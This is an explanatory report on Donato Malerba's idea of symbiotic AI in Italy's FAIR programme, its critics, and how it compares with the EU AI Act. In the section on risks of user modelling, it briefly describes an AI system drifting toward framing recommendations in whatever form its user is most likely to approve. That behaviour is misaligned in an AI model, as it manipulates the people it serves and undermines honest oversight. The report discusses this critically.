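# Donato Malerba on symbiotic, human-centred and trustworthy AI

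## Who is Donato Malerba, and what has he said publicly about AI?

Donato Malerba is a professor of computer science at the University of Bari, in southern Italy. He leads research there on symbiotic AI, which is designed to work in a team with people, with each side understanding and adapting to the other. The research is part of Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a national programme that Italy funds with European Union recovery money. Malerba contrasts symbiotic AI with what he calls autonomous AI, which pursues a goal with little or no human involvement. He argues that the push for autonomy has led researchers to neglect collaboration.

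### A career in data

Malerba works on machine learning and data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. He heads Bari's research group on "Knowledge Discovery and Data Engineering", according to *Donato Malerba*, a profile from the Slovenian postdoctoral programme SMASH. According to the biographical note in Malerba (2025), *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale* ("Rethinking artificial intelligence"), he directed the university's computer science department from 2015 to 2022 and the national big data laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computer science, from 2014 to 2021. He has been the laboratory's deputy director since then, according to the SMASH profile.

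In 2015 and 2016, Malerba sat on the boards of the Big Data Value Association, a European group of companies and research bodies, and the EU's public-private partnership on big data. In 2016 he was also general chair of a joint conference on learning theory and scientific discovery.

This background has some bearing on his later argument. One of Malerba's objections to the idea of full autonomy is that even the most advanced systems need examples that people have labelled, and people who work with data know how much human labour a machine that appears to act alone depends on.

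### FAIR and its symbiotic branch

The Italian research ministry, MUR, approved FAIR as a partnership of 27 participants, including universities, research institutes and companies such as Leonardo and Intesa Sanpaolo. MUR's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) puts the total cost at €122.0 million, with a ministry grant of €114.5 million. More than a third of the cost, €45.4 million, was for "cascade calls", competitions through which the partners fund outside organisations.

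The proposal's drafters observed that organisations were using AI mostly where little could go wrong, and much less than expected in healthcare, public administration and safety-critical industry. They blamed poor interfaces, users' worries about losing autonomy and oversight, and above all a lack of trust. They proposed research into "an AI that does not yet exist", able to collaborate with people and aware of its own limits. The programme was therefore interested in human-machine partnership partly for ethical reasons and partly to get the technology used.

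FAIR has a hub-and-spoke structure. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute that leads one of the spokes, the hub is a foundation in Pisa and the legal entity that coordinates the whole partnership. Each of the ten spokes is a university or research body that coordinates work on one theme. Pisa coordinates human-centred AI (Spoke 1), Bari symbiotic AI (Spoke 6) and Bologna pervasive AI (Spoke 8), and MUR groups these three as the spokes concerned with collaboration between people and machines. The other seven cover integrative, resilient, adaptive, high-quality, edge and exascale, green-aware, and "bio-socio-cognitive" AI.

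Seven other projects span the spokes. One deals with "adjustable autonomy", meaning systems that act independently but detect when they should request human supervision. FAIR as a whole therefore still includes work on autonomous AI, and Malerba's preference for symbiosis is the programme of one branch.

Spoke 6 began with two members on the ministry's list, the University of Bari and the National Institute for Nuclear Physics, and then grew through the cascade calls. A 2024 decree by Bari's rector, *Rettifica nominativi componenti Commissioni per la valutazione tecnico-scientifica proposte progettuali*, records that the university had €2.08 million to award for basic research in the spoke, and that the rector had put Malerba in charge of the university's FAIR project at the end of 2023. By 2025, Malerba reported that the spoke included six universities, one national research body and thirteen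 companies, with nineteen funded projects between them.

In one project, the company Planetek Italia works on symbiotic AI for observing the Earth from space. In another, the companies Martec and Logogramma are building a framework for industrial robots.

FAIR's research was due to end with the recovery funding. The IVU Laboratory's *FAIR WP 6.1* says the part of Spoke 6 concerned with designing symbiotic systems ran from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025. The partners met in Rome in December 2025, and the agenda in Fondazione FAIR's *FAIR General Conference 2025* (2025) included a session on what should follow the recovery plan and pitches to investors by projects hoping to become businesses. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *For a Human-Centered AI* describes the foundation as continuing in the role of a national infrastructure for AI. It is less clear whether Spoke 6 survives as a unit with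 its own funding.

### What the terms mean

Malerba defines symbiotic AI in terms of a mixed team of people and artificial agents that share a goal and both learn and adapt as they work. The team should reach its goal, and everyone involved should also understand the reasons for the choices made and the constraints on them.

This requires the machine to reason about what a person knows, intends and is likely to do. Malerba calls this ability a computational "theory of mind", after the psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute thoughts to others. The person must also be able to follow how the machine reached its decision. For example, an autonomous diagnostic system would give a doctor a diagnosis, while a symbiotic one would also have to work out what the doctor already suspects and has missed, and present its reasoning in a form the doctor could check and correct.

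This definition is ambitious, and some of his colleagues are more cautious about how much understanding they attribute to machines. Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024), whose work Malerba cites, write that machines generate informational meaning "engineeringly (and not cognitively)", unlike human understanding. They conclude that symbiosis needs a human-centred approach to design.

Human-centred AI is designed around people's needs, abilities and control. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), by another group of Malerba's colleagues at Bari, treats symbiotic systems as a specific type of human-centred system. In these systems, people and AI collaborate for longer and more deeply, augmenting one another without reducing human autonomy or the AI's performance.

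FAIR assigned human-centred AI and symbiotic AI to different spokes, but the boundary between them is not entirely clear. In MUR's summary, human-centred AI should "co-evolve" with people, while symbiotic AI should promote effective interaction and collaboration. Malerba, however, describes symbiotic AI in terms of co-evolution.

Trustworthy AI is a term of European policy. An EU expert group set it out in guidelines of 2019, as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The idea has since passed into the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Evas (2024), in *European Framework on AI*, lists as "trustworthy AI requirements" for high-risk systems:

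- risk management
- data quality
- documentation and traceability
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness

Trustworthiness is a standard that a system meets or fails to meet, while symbiosis is a way of dividing work between a person and a machine, so a system can have one without the other. A largely automatic system might satisfy every item on the list if someone competent supervises it, and a highly adaptive symbiotic system might still leak its users' data.

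### Older ideas of partnership

In 1960, long before modern AI, the American psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Tong (2026) treats it as the origin of the field in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. Computers of the time could only solve problems that people had already fully formulated. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to take part in decisions as a situation unfolded, so that a person could think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

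Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a different plan in a report on "augmenting human intellect". He wanted to design a whole system made up of a person, the language in which they frame ideas, the artefacts they use (such as screens and computers), the methods for working with them, and the training needed to do so. Improving the machine alone would achieve little if the other parts stayed the same. The programme led to a famous 1968 demonstration of the computer mouse, hypertext and live text editing.

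Tong sees this as the start of a lasting disagreement over whether designers should build teammates or tools, with Licklider representing the equal partner and Engelbart the instrument under human control. The contrast is useful but a little too sharp. By Tong's own account, Licklider proposed a close working relationship, but hardly one of equals. People would set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision.

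The disagreement matters for placing Malerba because the best-known advocate of human-centred AI, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, firmly believes that AI should be a tool. Shneiderman's framework treats automation and human control as two separate scales and aims for a high level of both, as in a digital camera that handles focus and exposure while the photographer decides on the picture. He also wants designers to stop describing machines as teammates, since the metaphor blurs who is responsible.

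Malerba draws on both traditions. His view that AI should strengthen human cognitive abilities is close to Engelbart's, but he also writes of moving beyond AI as a simple tool towards "shared agency", which Shneiderman warns against. He does not discuss this history, and his bibliography of five works includes nothing by Licklider or Engelbart. His version of symbiosis also requires more of the machine than Licklider's did, since the machine has to form a picture of its partner's state of mind.

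### The public record

Technical research aside, Malerba's public statements on AI are few, and they come from academic settings, with no press interview among them. In order of date:

- 2019, a round table. Malerba took part in a discussion in Bari on AI in healthcare, as head of the department that hosted it. The notice that Exprivia (2022), an Italian technology company, reproduced gives the names of the speakers and not their remarks.
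- 2024, an editorial. Malerba and Pasquadibisceglie (2024), in *Data-Centric AI*, introduced a journal's special issue on improving AI through better data.
- May 2025, a talk. Malerba spoke in Bari at the annual conference of GARR, Italy's research and education network. His slides, also under the title *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale*, cover the limits of autonomous AI, the symbiotic alternative and the projects of Spoke 6. Near the end comes a note of restraint: "symbiotic, yes, but without exaggerating".
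- 2025, a paper. The conference proceedings carry a five-page version of the talk, with Malerba as sole author. It is the fullest statement of his position.
- May 2026, a journal article. Malerba, Poggi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric AI Manifesto*, set out a general method for putting data quality first. Malerba is the first of twelve authors, so not every sentence in it is necessarily his.

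Malerba is not on the preliminary agenda for FAIR's December 2025 conference. Colleagues from Bari presented the work on symbiotic AI there. Rosa Lanzilotti spoke on building symbiotic systems that comply with the law, and Giovanna Castellano spoke on estimating blood pressure from video.

The 2026 article deserves a closer look, as the most recent item and the only one with any mathematics. Malerba and colleagues compare two ways of improving a predictive system. In the usual, "model-centric" way, engineers keep the data fixed and try out different model designs. They fit each design to a set of training data and keep the one that makes the smallest error on a separate validation set. The "data-centric" way reverses this. The design stays fixed, and the engineers try out different versions of the training data, admitting only versions with a higher quality score than the original. For a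 dataset D, the score can be a weighted sum:

q(D) = w₁e(D) + w₂r(D) + w₃c(D) + w₄ρ(D)

Here e is the proportion of records free of error, r is relevance to the task, c is completeness and ρ is consistency. Before they start, the engineers choose weights that add up to one. Because the model design and the validation set never change, the engineers can attribute any fall in error to the change in the data.

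Holding the model fixed while improving the data is a sensible way to measure what better data contributes. But it cannot show what a better model would have added, so it cannot support the article's larger claim that data quality matters more than model complexity. The worked example is also modest. It comes from a tutorial by Cleanlab, which makes software for finding errors in data, and uses 1,000 customer service requests in ten categories. The software flagged requests that people had probably labelled wrongly. Removing the worst of them and retraining the same classifier raised its accuracy. The article describes this as an illustration, not a full validation.

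Symbiosis comes up only briefly, in a passage on generative AI. Malerba and his co-authors write that machines alone cannot solve real-world tasks, and that people and AI should form ensembles whose members learn from one another. They offer this as a premise and do not test it. Still, the passage connects the two halves of his work, because human choices shape the data that AI systems learn from, so human judgment has to stay involved in how people build and use those systems.

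Malerba has no recorded position on the larger controversies about AI. The closest he comes is a warning that AI which is not symbiotic risks being "misaligned", by which he means out of step with people's values, needs and expectations. Neither the talk nor the 2025 paper discusses whether AI could cause human extinction or whether developers should pause their work. Both are short pieces about designing systems that collaborate, and his views on those questions cannot be inferred from them.

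## Why does he want AI to work with people instead of alone?

Malerba starts his case for symbiotic AI with the historical claim that researchers spent decades trying to build machines that solve problems by themselves, and that the results reflect that aim. He made this case in the paper published in GARR's *Frontiere Digitali* in September 2025, and the slides from his talk cover some steps in more detail.

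### Why research pursued autonomy

According to Malerba, industry pursued autonomous AI because it could lower labour costs, and because a company could copy an autonomous system and install it anywhere without people on site to run it. Researchers also inherited a picture of intelligence as logical calculation, independent of the body, the surroundings and society. If the mind is a kind of software, a machine can in principle run all of it alone. Malerba calls this picture Cartesian. The label is loose, since Descartes thought no machine could reason, but the picture did shape early AI.

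Then there was the appeal of the challenge, and the publicity. A success for autonomous AI "makes news", as his slides put it, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the example. (The slide says Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. It won a single game that year and the match in 1997.)

Finally, he argues that the main learning methods also favour autonomous AI. In supervised learning, a system generalises from labelled examples and needs no further instruction. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions and learns from rewards. The paper's diagram of autonomous AI shows an agent that perceives its environment, acts, and receives a reward for its performance. The diagram includes no person, so nothing in the training rewards the agent for being easy to understand.

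The point about learning methods holds better for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning, which doesn't determine who acts on a model's output. For example, a hospital can use a model trained by supervised learning to recognise tumours either to issue diagnoses or to flag scans for a radiologist.

### What he thinks went wrong

Full autonomy, Malerba writes, often turns out to be an illusion. Besides labelling the data, people make choices that reflect their own values and priorities, so human intervention is present at every stage, though usually out of sight. He then lists faults in the systems themselves:

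- Models learned from data are opaque, which makes it hard to check their decisions or to say who is responsible for an error.
- People outside the decision process cannot step in when something is about to go wrong.
- Systems are often fragile in situations that their training did not cover.
- A system can work correctly in the technical sense and still produce results that conflict with social norms, ethical principles or what people need.
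- Machines cannot negotiate meaning, as people do when they sort out an ambiguous request between them.

Only the second of these comes from autonomy itself. Opacity and fragility come from machine learning, whoever makes the final decision. A driverless metro train can run on rules that its engineers can read line by line, while a neural network that only advises a doctor may be unreadable. Malerba partly concedes this, since he attributes opacity to "models learned from data" and treats it as an obstacle to collaboration. A system that only gives advice can also recommend something unfair. And while autonomous systems depend on people for labels, a symbiotic system would depend on people even more.

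The complaint about meaning has become outdated fastest. It was fair of a classifier that only returns a label, but a language model can ask its user what a request meant. For example, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) concerns training models to revise their answers by anticipating how users will respond. Engineers could build that ability into a system that otherwise works alone for hours.

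A weaker version of the argument still holds, because autonomy removes the person who might have caught these faults, even though it does not cause most of them. How much that matters depends on how often people catch them, and Malerba offers little evidence on this beyond a chess example.

### The alternative, worked through

Under Malerba's definition of symbiotic AI, the user and the AI must understand each other. The AI adapts to the user's mental model and the user adapts to the AI's, which he calls "cognitive bidirectionality".

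In a hypothetical case, a hospital security analyst works with an intrusion detector, a program that watches the computer network for signs of attack. Early one morning, a server starts sending a large volume of patient records to an unfamiliar address abroad.

An autonomous detector compares the traffic with past attacks, puts the probability of theft at 97% and cuts the server off. In fact, the hospital was moving its backups to a new provider. Doctors lose access to the records for two hours, and the analyst finds a log with a score but no reason. Most of the faults Malerba describes appear in this case. The detector learned from traffic that earlier analysts had labelled, and its training data contained nothing like the new provider. Its settings prioritised stopping a theft over keeping records available, which the doctors might have disputed. It also had no way to check whether an unusual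 transfer was planned.

A symbiotic detector would keep a record of what the analyst knows. It has logged that she opened the notice about the new provider, so it gives little space to the destination, which she can explain. Instead it highlights that one of the transfers comes from an account nobody has used for eight months, which she has probably missed. She checks what produced the score and finds that most of it comes from the unfamiliar address. She marks the address as legitimate and the score falls, but the dormant account still looks wrong. She blocks that account and lets the backup run.

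Afterwards, both sides have adapted. The detector treats the new provider as normal and flags dormant accounts sooner. She has learned that it scores new destinations too high but is good at spotting dormant accounts.

The example favours the symbiotic design because the analyst had time to think. Some malicious software can lock up a server within minutes, and a detector that waited for her would act too late. A real system would need a rule for when to act alone, which was the subject of FAIR's separate project on adjustable autonomy. A simpler tool could also have handled much of this case. An autonomous detector linked to the hospital's maintenance calendar could have matched the transfer to the planned backup without modelling what anyone was thinking.

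### What the research branch had to deliver

Malerba's paper sets out five challenges for symbiotic AI, and his slides match them to the work packages of Spoke 6. FAIR ended on 30 April 2026, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler. The most concrete account of the work is the University of Bari's *Bando a cascata*, the cascade call for the spoke's €2.08 million of basic research. It divides the money as follows.

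| Challenge | Work packages | What applicants had to deliver | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 6.1 | Interfaces developed with their future users, with user control and explanations that users can easily understand | €130,895 |
| Understanding people | 6.2 | Methods for interpreting text, speech and video, and for working out who the user is and what they need | €300,000 |
| Using human input | 6.3 | Systems that combine learning from data with explicit reasoning over knowledge graphs, which are searchable networks of facts | €300,000 |
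| Trust and transparency | 6.4 to 6.6 | Explanations in ordinary language, legal and ethical design guidelines, and ways to reuse data and models | €850,000 |
| Infrastructure | 6.7 | Methods for very large datasets and for networks of small devices with little computing power | €500,000 |

The third challenge is the most central to Malerba's argument. He wants systems to treat what people contribute as a resource, even when it is incomplete or uncertain, and he adds in his slides that a system must reason about when and how to use it. In the hospital example, the detector would have to decide how far to trust the analyst's assurance about the new address, because an attacker might have sent the notice she read.

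The fourth challenge is the broadest. It includes explanations that show what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result, and explanations that users can question in a dialogue. It also includes sustainability, which for Malerba covers the burden that labelling data places on people. The remedies he lists, such as learning from partly labelled data, would reduce the human work that goes into AI. This is consistent with his position, since he wants people to be involved in decisions rather than kept at repetitive labelling.

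The fifth has the weakest connection to symbiosis, since any large AI system needs infrastructure. One of the spoke's examples in the Fondazione FAIR programme for December 2025 was a system for collecting data from high-energy physics experiments. The fifth received almost four times as much of this money as human-centred design, but the call covered only the outside partners' share, and the spoke's full budget may have been divided differently.

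### Does the machine need a theory of mind?

Malerba thinks the machine must be able to model its partner, an ability he calls a computational "theory of mind". The term is awkward because philosophers use it for the doctrine that the mind is a computer, which is close to the view he blames for the pursuit of autonomy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether modelling the partner helps. They had 68 people make burgers with an AI partner in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where each player depends on what the other has done. The partner ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Each participant played with two versions of it, one that inferred the person's state from their actions and messages and one that did not. The researchers also divided participants into four groups with different messaging rules,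 from no messages to messages in both directions.

The theory-of-mind module did not significantly change the team's score, but it helped people understand the agent and feel better understood by it. Two-way messaging lowered performance, and most participants found that communicating added to their burden. They judged the agent mainly by its actions.

Malerba wants a team to reach its goal and to understand the reasons for its choices, and the experiment supports the second aim more than the first. Even that support is limited, because people can feel understood without being understood. But the experiment used a frantic kitchen game, which leaves little time for explanation, and a small model from 2024. An analyst with ten minutes to examine an alert might gain more.

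Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, go further and argue that collaboration does not require a machine with a theory of mind. They write that what researchers call theory of mind in AI is the prediction of behaviour from statistical patterns. They cite a test in which GPT-4, since superseded, answered about 90% of questions about people's mental states correctly but correctly predicted what those people would do only about 50% of the time. They would rather study how both partners' behaviour changes as the two work together on a real project.

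Malerba could accept most of this. His definition already includes mutual adaptation, and his argument doesn't require the machine to have experiences. A detector that reliably predicts which alerts the analyst will overlook is useful whether or not it understands her. But then the term "theory of mind" implies more than the design requires, and the 2025 paper would lose little by dropping it.

### The risks of a machine that models its user

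Even a purely statistical model of the analyst would hold sensitive information, such as which warnings she ignores and how her attention drops towards the end of a shift. Her employer might want that information for a performance review.

The spoke's own plans point in this direction. The University of Bari asked applicants for the second challenge to propose ways to "acquire and exploit user's personal information". *Human Understanding Capabilities of Symbiotic AI systems in FAIR* (Amodio, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023), a plan by Malerba's colleagues, proposed inferring users' psychological attributes, including personality, from their conversations. The plan calls for consent and anonymisation when discussing training data, but mentions neither when discussing user modelling. Anonymisation would be of limited use there anyway, since the system is supposed to learn about the particular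 person using it.

Such inferences are already possible. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inferred users' characteristics from a language model's internal activity, with 80% average accuracy on real conversations. Accuracy rose as a conversation went on, which matters for a partnership meant to last for years.

Manipulation is harder to guard against because it draws on theory of mind, the same ability that good collaboration draws on. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) therefore calls this ability "dual-use". If the hospital's detector learns from the analyst's approvals, it might come to present its recommendations in whatever form she is most likely to approve, even if nobody intended it. The paper also notes that people's preferences change and that AI systems may influence them. This is a problem for Malerba's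 idea of a partner that "co-evolves" with a person and adapts to their values, since the partner may have helped to form those values.

The paper notes that people project human characteristics onto artificial agents and that this affects their well-being. Malerba takes this as a reason to build partners instead of substitutes, but it could equally be a reason for caution. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) warns that companies could exploit the tendency by designing agents to seem compassionate, and that users may never learn what a system has inferred about them.

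Symbiotic AI remains possible, but this suggests limits on what such a system should model. A detector needs to track which notices the analyst has read, but has much less need to track her mood. Malerba's first two challenges both include users' emotions, but the EU's AI Act already bans most systems that infer emotions at work. A system can also check its guesses. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), some of the industry practitioners who sketched this kind of AI had a self-driving car confirm that a pedestrian meant to cross before the car acted.

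### Whether "symbiosis" is the right word

Some of the sharpest doubts about symbiotic AI come from Malerba's own university. In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, who work in philosophy and computer science, question whether a term from biology can apply to machines at all. Symbiosis joins two living things. AI systems share some features of life, such as improving with experience, but they have no drive to keep existing and no good of their own to pursue. The three researchers think this gap may be impossible to close.

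In his slides, Malerba promises "mutually advantageous" relations between people and machines. But if a machine has no interests, it cannot gain an advantage, and the other party that benefits is presumably the company that sells it.

Defining symbiosis as a partnership between two intelligences also leaves the question open, because the answer depends on what counts as intelligence. If any organised problem-solving counts, people already live in symbiosis with their phones. If intelligence requires something like an animal's brain, symbiosis will require much better robots. If only human beings have it, symbiotic AI is science fiction or far in the future.

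Carnevale and colleagues conclude that symbiosis "in essence, does not exist". They take a constructivist view, in which people create symbiosis through the way they use a technology in a particular setting. They compare it to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal type", a deliberately simplified concept that researchers use to make sense of reality. On this view, an engineer cannot tell whether a system is symbiotic by inspecting its algorithm. The same detector might be symbiotic in a hospital where analysts have the time and authority to challenge it, but not in one where they approve every alert to keep up.

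They therefore propose to screen each system in its setting. Developers would describe the model, the kind of symbiosis, the data, whether the system is proportionate to its purpose, and who is responsible for what. Proportionality is the most useful for the privacy problem because it requires developers to show that the task needs each piece of data the system collects.

Malerba cites this work approvingly in a single sentence, where he puts "symbiotic" in quotation marks. He does not mention its doubts, though he almost certainly knew of them. Francesca Lisi, one of the work's three authors, chaired the session in which he gave his talk, according to GARR's programme. The constructivist reading would make his position easier to defend. He would have to show only that a particular arrangement of people and software works well for the people in it, not that machines can be partners in any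 deep sense. But it would also undercut his most sweeping claim, that the AI of the future "must be symbiotic", because no design could guarantee symbiosis.

His final slide suggests he is wary of large claims himself. Below the call not to exaggerate, he adds that "we are still a long way from other visions of symbiotic AI". He does not name these visions, but Carnevale and colleagues discuss a possible example, Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. They imagine an implant that becomes more autonomous by learning from its owner's neural activity, which reduces the owner's control over both the implant and themselves. Malerba proposes something much more modest, mixed teams of people and software.

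### Five promised benefits

At the end of the paper, Malerba writes that symbiotic AI can ease fears about jobs, reduce bias and discrimination, strengthen transparency and control, improve privacy and security, and promote responsible innovation.

He explains clearly how transparency and control work. A person who can follow the machine's reasoning and takes part in the decision can correct it. This follows almost directly from the definition, although people may still approve what they have not understood.

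Requiring a human partner only partly protects jobs. It keeps at least one person employed, but one analyst with a good detector might do the work of three. The slide from the talk mentions mitigating job losses, while the paper mentions only easing the *fear* of replacement, which is a safer claim.

The argument that working with people makes AI less biased is weaker. A human partner might notice that a system treats one group unfairly. But Malerba says that human choices shape these systems from the start, and a partner can add their own prejudices. Modelling users can also introduce bias, for instance if a system assumes that women are more prone to anxiety.

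He does not explain how symbiosis would produce responsible innovation. The spoke's legal and ethical research might contribute, but developers of autonomous systems could follow the same guidelines.

Privacy is the least convincing item, because a system that adapts to a person's knowledge, intentions and emotions has to collect more about that person than one that ignores them. The most promising remedy is edge computing, which Malerba mentions in his fifth challenge, but only as a way to make symbiotic systems efficient and scalable. Edge computing processes data on a local device instead of sending it to a central server, so it could keep the model of the analyst on her own machine and out of her employer's files.

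## How do his ideas on trust, fairness and oversight compare with EU rules?

Malerba does not mention the AI Act in his May 2025 talk or in the paper that followed. In the paper, he writes that cooperation requires trust, that people must be able to understand and accept an AI system's decisions, and that developers should build in ethical values and legal principles. He is slightly more specific in the slides from the talk, where he proposes methods for building legal rules into algorithmic decisions so that systems meet standards the community shares, though he does not say which laws or whose standards he means.

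His colleagues in Spoke 6 made the link to the Act. In *Symbiotic AI* (2024), Calvano, Curci and colleagues began looking in the Act for design principles for symbiotic systems. In *Acceptability of Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lisi, Carnevale and colleagues planned a way to put ethical rules into a machine. The machine would extract the facts of a case, and a person would judge the case. The machine would then derive a rule from the judgment and show it to the person for correction. Lisi and colleagues think this can work only within one field at a time, such as medicine.

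The EU AI Act instead places duties on the companies that make AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). They comply through design, testing, documentation and supervision, and no article requires a machine to reason about the law.

### The seven requirements of 2019

The EU's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. They are voluntary but shaped the Act. The table lists their seven requirements alongside the closest parts of the Act and Malerba's statements.

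| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest part of the AI Act | Malerba's position |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | People share in decisions and can correct the machine |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 | Criticises fragile systems, sets no standard |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, alongside data protection law | Promises better privacy, but wants systems that interpret emotions and intentions |
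| Transparency | Articles 13 and 50 | Wants explainable AI, with explanations in ordinary language |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias checks under Article 10 | Promises less bias, gives no method |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes under Article 95 | Wants sustainable AI, including less labelling work for people |
| Accountability | Duties and fines for providers and deployers | Notes that opaque models make responsibility hard to assign |

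Malerba's aims and the EU's largely overlap. The clearest difference concerns trust. The guidelines set out what would make a system worthy of trust, whereas Malerba calls in his slides for systems that meet human expectations and "promote human trust", so that they fit into people's work "without friction". But people can trust a system that does not deserve it, and some friction may be useful if it makes a person stop and check.

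Calvano and colleagues' early work has the same weakness. They wrote in 2024 that "humans must fully trust systems" for symbiosis to occur. They also proposed measuring trustworthiness partly by how closely a system's decisions match what its users expect and want, which would give a system a higher score for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and requires certain disclosures for others, including chatbots. It sets few duties for most remaining systems.

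The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems the Act lists by use, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. FAIR therefore finished its research before Articles 10, 13 and 14 applied.

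Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

This is close to the data quality score in the 2026 article that Malerba co-wrote, but the score has no separate term for representativeness, which matters most for fairness. A set of medical records could include very few women and still score well, unless the engineers counted balance between the sexes as part of relevance or completeness.

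Neither Malerba nor the Act settles what counts as fair. Suppose a hospital's triage system misses 5% of urgent cases among men and 15% among women. Its developers could equalise those rates, but perhaps only by sending more women with minor complaints to the front of the queue. Article 10 would require the provider to look for such a disparity, but it does not specify which trade-off to accept. Malerba writes that symbiotic AI can reduce discrimination, but does not discuss such trade-offs.

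**Transparency.** Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. These instructions describe the system in general, whereas Malerba wants the person working with it to understand the reasons for a particular decision. Article 86 comes closer by giving people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. But that right belongs to the patient or job applicant, while Malerba is mainly concerned with the professional who works with the system.

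Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and requires deployers to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions. Malerba wants symbiotic systems to interpret emotions, so the second duty would affect many of them, even where the Act allows inferring emotions.

**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

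- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Malerba would presumably welcome these rules, since one of his objections to autonomous AI is that people outside the decision cannot step in. But Article 14 provides for people to supervise the system without requiring the system to understand or adapt to them, and mutual adaptation is central to his proposal.

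The Act also makes it harder to get adaptive systems approved. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Article 43 exempts changes in a system that keeps learning only if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A diagnostic system that adjusted to each doctor within fixed limits could meet that condition, but one that "co-evolved" freely with a doctor for years probably could not.

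Many symbiotic systems would fall outside these duties. The hospital's intrusion detector is one, because under recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The symbiotic version could still become high-risk if the hospital used the detector's model of the analyst to evaluate her performance, because the Act lists AI that monitors workers as high-risk.

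### Why trustworthiness is not enough for symbiosis

The most detailed attempt to connect symbiotic AI with the Act is *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review by Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025). They ran five searches of the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2024 and found 762 papers. They removed 158 duplicates, discarded 365 papers based on titles and keywords, and kept 58 after reading the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the rest. They coded the 58 papers by theme, starting from an earlier list of AI principles and revising it as they read.

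Four principles came out of the coding:

- transparency, which includes explaining outputs and making them interpretable
- fairness, which covers non-discrimination and accurate information
- automation level, meaning how much a person supervises or directly controls the system
- protection of privacy, safety and security

Further grouping produced three broader properties: trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability. Calvano and colleagues hold that trustworthiness covers all four principles but is "not a sufficient condition" for symbiosis. They consider a system trustworthy if people can oversee or control it, it behaves fairly and it respects them. Symbiosis also requires people and the system to keep improving by learning from each other.

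That conclusion is sound, but it follows more from their definition of symbiosis than from the 58 papers. Their search for "symbiotic AI" together with the AI Act returned only one result. The four principles therefore summarise what researchers wrote about the Act, and would suit almost any responsible AI system. Calvano and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the Act's emphasis on trustworthy AI may have shaped the literature and that researchers have neglected the psychological factors that could affect symbiosis. They also found that few papers proposed technical solutions, and that work on transparency was only weakly connected to work on fairness.

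In *A Procedural Idea of Decision-making in the Context of Symbiotic AI* (2024), Marra, Pulito and colleagues, another group at Bari, criticised EU law for barely addressing two-way cooperation between people and AI. They cited Article 3 of the draft Act, which defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that can influence its surroundings. They argued that this definition treats AI "only as an autonomous product" and leaves out the procedures through which people take part in a decision.

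The definition, which the final Act kept almost word for word, is weak evidence for the criticism. "Varying levels" can include low ones, and the listed outputs include recommendations, which somebody still has to accept or reject. The definition also only determines which systems the law covers, while the rules on participation are in Articles 14 and 86. The criticism is stronger on adaptation, since no article requires a system to learn from its user. It is not obvious that the Act should require this, because a fixed tool is often easier to test.

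Marra and colleagues' remedy, which is more useful than their complaint, is to treat symbiosis as a matter of procedure, with the criminal trial as the model. In a trial, the parties can test the evidence and the judge has to give reasons. If software predicted that a defendant would reoffend, the court could use the prediction only under "significant human control", an idea Marra and colleagues borrow from United Nations debates on autonomous weapons. The judge would have to justify relying on the software and the criteria behind its output, and the parties could check that the court had used it correctly. This protects the person the decision affects, who hardly appears in Malerba's picture of a team working towards a shared goal.

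### Explanations that improve the machine

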